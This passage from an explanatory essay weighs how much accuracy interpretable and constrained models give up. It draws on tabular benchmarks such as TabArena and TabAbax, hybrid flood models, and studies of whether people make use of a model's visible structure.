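*Distillation* instead trains a simple model to imitate the black box. This can help when data are scarce, because the black box can label any number of artificial examples without adding random noise. But an additive model that imitates x₁ + x₂x₃ still can't represent the product, so it misses half of the variance, just as it would if trained directly on the data. A simple model that imitates the black box closely can replace it, as the rogue-wave equation almost could.

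Some researchers now use black boxes to build constrained models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models to decide which features an additive model should combine. GAMformer, a pretrained network described in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), produces the curves of an additive model for a new dataset without further training. These methods may reduce the risk of grouping the wrong features, which was one of the best arguments for starting with a flexible model.

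### What recent benchmarks found

The most useful comparisons use *tabular* data, which has a row for each case and a column for each feature. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They tested 16 types of model and trained about 25 million models.

The additive model in this benchmark is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). It is a GA²M (a sum of single-feature curves and terms for selected pairs of features) built from small decision trees instead of neural modules. Its competitors include CatBoost, which adds up many decision trees that can combine features freely, and RealMLP, an ordinary neural network with carefully chosen settings.

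TabArena ranks models by *Elo*, the rating system used in chess. The expected chance that a model with rating R₁ beats one with rating R₂ on a dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. In the 2025 results, EBM had 1,292 points, CatBoost 1,489 and RealMLP 1,569. EBM would therefore be expected to beat CatBoost on about a quarter of the datasets.

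*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a later version of the leaderboard, with 99 entries. It includes much stronger pretrained models such as TabPFN-3.5, which takes a new table's training rows as context and predicts without adjusting its weights. In the table below, "Distance from the best" is the percentage by which the best entry's error was lower, averaged over the datasets. A default random forest has 1,000 points.

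| Model | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Distance from the best | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Distance from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,070 | 32% | 435 | 39% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22% | 1,150 | 16% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 19% | 1,521 | 10% |
| RealMLP | 1,464 | 18% | 1,670 | 7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,845 | 9% | 2,144 | 3% |

In *classification*, where the model predicts a category, EBM is fairly close to CatBoost and would be expected to beat it on 36% of the datasets. In *regression*, where the model predicts a number, EBM would be expected to beat CatBoost on only about 11%. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no answer carries less information than an exact number, so a missing interaction is harder to detect in classification. The regression ratings are less certain because they come from only 13 datasets.

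These percentages can make small differences look large. For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark defines error as one minus the AUC. If the best model has an AUC of 0.90, a model with an AUC of 0.88 has an error of 0.12 instead of 0.10, which puts it 17% away from the best. Many users would hardly notice the difference. Elo's weakness is that it counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

Erickson and colleagues found that pretrained models were strongest on small datasets, which counts against the idea that small datasets favour constraints. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly for small datasets. That may still hold when the networks are trained from scratch.

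Pretraining can explain this, because the network learns general patterns in data before it is given the new table. Cheng and colleagues trained their model entirely on artificial tables generated from random causal graphs. The first stage of the training procedure they followed has 500,000 steps with 64 tables each, or 32 million tables. This exposes the network to many possible relations between features, so it needs fewer examples to detect one in a new table. Pretraining therefore brings the same benefit as an expert's constraint, but the network has no parts that correspond to named mechanisms.

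Neither leaderboard includes a network with feature groups chosen by experts, so they measure the accuracy lost to additivity in general. Erickson and colleagues also tested the models without feature engineering, and they say adding it could change the ranking. A derived input such as distance to the centre might help an additive model more than it helps a tree or network that can find the interaction itself.

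### Where does the gap disappear?

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, trains EBM with and without feature pairs on six datasets, which makes it easier to see how much banning interactions reduces accuracy. The first three rows of the table show errors (lower is better), and the rest show AUC (higher is better).

| Dataset | Linear | EBM, curves only | EBM with pairs | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
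| California house prices | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Titanic survival | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

For bicycle rentals, leaving out pairs doubles the error. The time of day probably affects rentals differently on working days, when people commute, than at weekends, and separate curves for hour and day cannot represent that. For income and diabetes, pairs hardly matter, and on diabetes even a linear model comes within 0.006 of the best score in the table. The Titanic scores varied by about 0.04 between test splits, so the differences between models mean little there.

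An expert who knew about commuting could put hour and type of day in the same group and avoid much of the loss in accuracy. The accuracy lost to a constraint therefore depends less on how strict it is than on whether it rules out an interaction that affects the outcome.

Koike also argues that EBM's pair plots are often too irregular to interpret or check, even though EBM counts as a transparent model. BAM, the alternative, adds up 15 simple hills or valleys, each a function of at most two features. Its error is a third higher than that of EBM with pairs for bicycle rentals and about a quarter higher for California houses. Making an additive model simple enough to read therefore reduces accuracy separately from any loss caused by making it additive. BAM's training is also sensitive to its starting values, so Koike trained it ten times for each test and kept the version with the lowest training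 error. Other starting values may have led to different pairs of features, so the uniqueness problem arises here too.

A network can also be made more readable without restricting its inputs. *XNNTab* (2025) does this by breaking a trained network's internal numbers down into features that people can describe with rules. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 on seven datasets, the same as an ordinary network's. The boosted-tree program XGBoost averaged 0.83 and logistic regression 0.58. The accuracy is encouraging, but the new features can mix any of the inputs, so the structural claim that can be made for B and L can't be made for XNNTab.

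Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression consistently ranked highest in regression, but the ranking in classification was not stable. They also cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That conclusion is hard to accept in general given the newer leaderboard, especially for regression. Rudin's claim is easier to defend in its more modest form, that on many datasets the loss of accuracy is small enough to accept.

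### Do constrained models cope better with the unfamiliar?

TabArena tests models on random samples from the same data they were trained on, so it doesn't measure how well they perform outside the training range. Supporters of hybrid models often expect a scientific equation to help there, because a law of nature should also hold in conditions nobody has recorded.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, tested this on floods in 531 American river basins. For each basin, they calculated the five-year flood, the flow that the river exceeds in one year out of five on average. They trained the models only on years when the flow stayed below this level and tested them on years when it exceeded it.

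Over the whole test period, the median streamflow scores were 0.75 for an LSTM, which is a black-box model, 0.71 for Feng and colleagues' hybrid of an LSTM and the HBV equations, and 0.64 for the HBV equations alone. The LSTM did best overall, even in years with unusually large floods.

The researchers then looked at 17,580 flood peaks. The LSTM had slightly lower errors for peaks up to the 25-year flood. For larger floods, no model was clearly more accurate, and the differences between the LSTM and the hybrid were smaller than the differences between training runs with different random starts. For floods that occur less than once in 50 years, typical errors were close to 60%, so none of the models was satisfactory.

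The most extreme floods did expose a weakness of the LSTM. Its prediction is a weighted sum of 128 internal numbers,

prediction = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈h₁₂₈

and the LSTM's design keeps every h between −1 and 1. However much rain falls, the prediction can't exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₂₈|. After training, this limit was 83.9 millimetres of water per day, while a few of the largest observed floods exceeded 200. In the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better on floods above the 100-year level, and in seven of the ten basins with the highest errors there, those floods were above the LSTM's limit.

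HBV's stores have no maximum outflow, and its equations must account for all the water that enters the stores, so the hybrid could predict larger floods. But the test exaggerated the hybrid's advantage. A forecaster would train the LSTM on all the available years, which should raise its limit, although some limit would remain.

In dry regions, the equations made the hybrid less accurate. Intense rain there can run straight over the ground into the river, but HBV first sends all water through a store, which delays and flattens the peak. The network adjusted β, one of the parameters it controls, to compensate, until β reached the edge of its permitted range. In two of the largest floods, more water left the basin than was recorded entering it as rain. A model that conserves water can't reproduce such a flood unless the missing water comes from another source, such as melting snow.

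The same equations therefore helped where their assumptions held and did harm where those assumptions failed. Dimensionless inputs had a clearer advantage in the pendulum experiment, where the rescaled pendulums obeyed the built-in rule exactly. Whether a constrained model generalises better depends on how well its constraint holds, and the flood study offers at most weak evidence that constrained models do generalise better. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found no strong evidence of a significant difference between the LSTM and the hybrid.

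The poor result for HBV alone may be due more to how people fit its parameters than to its equations. The researchers fitted HBV separately for each basin but trained the LSTM and the hybrid on all 531 together. *Beware of complexity bias* (2026) attributes much of the gap between HBV and LSTMs to parameters that fit the training period but not later years. For example, HBV has a fast outlet that opens only when the water in a store rises above a threshold. Fitting can set the threshold so that the outlet opens for just a few large floods, then adjust the outflow rate to match those floods. Even a model with about a dozen parameters can overfit in this way. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) claims that a process-based model can match the accuracy of deep learning on three continents. If that result holds up, hydrological models can use equations without the usual loss of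 accuracy.

### Do people use the structure they can see?

Giving up accuracy for a visible structure makes more sense if the structure helps people predict the model's behavior or notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested both in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions.

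People who saw the formula with two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting large mistakes, such as when the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted participants from how unusual the apartment was.

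The experiment's result is a serious concern because a linear formula with two features is far easier to read than B or L. But the participants were not estate agents and had little time to learn the model. Specialists who study a model for weeks may do better, though the experiment did not test this.

Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing explanations of it. Only a few of the explanation methods clearly helped, and people's ratings did not predict how much they helped. The 56 teachers who rated InterpretCC's explanations might therefore have preferred the model without being able to predict its answers any better.

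The best-known example of experts correcting a model they could inspect comes from medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. Sending such patients home based on the prediction would have been dangerous.

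In an additive model, a doctor can find the asthma term and remove or change it. A black box could learn the same pattern, but it would be spread across thousands of weights and hard to find. Correcting the term would probably make the model slightly less accurate on a benchmark drawn from the old hospital records, because asthma patients in those records did die less often. The doctors could recognise the problem because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They might not have noticed a wrong curve for a less familiar condition.
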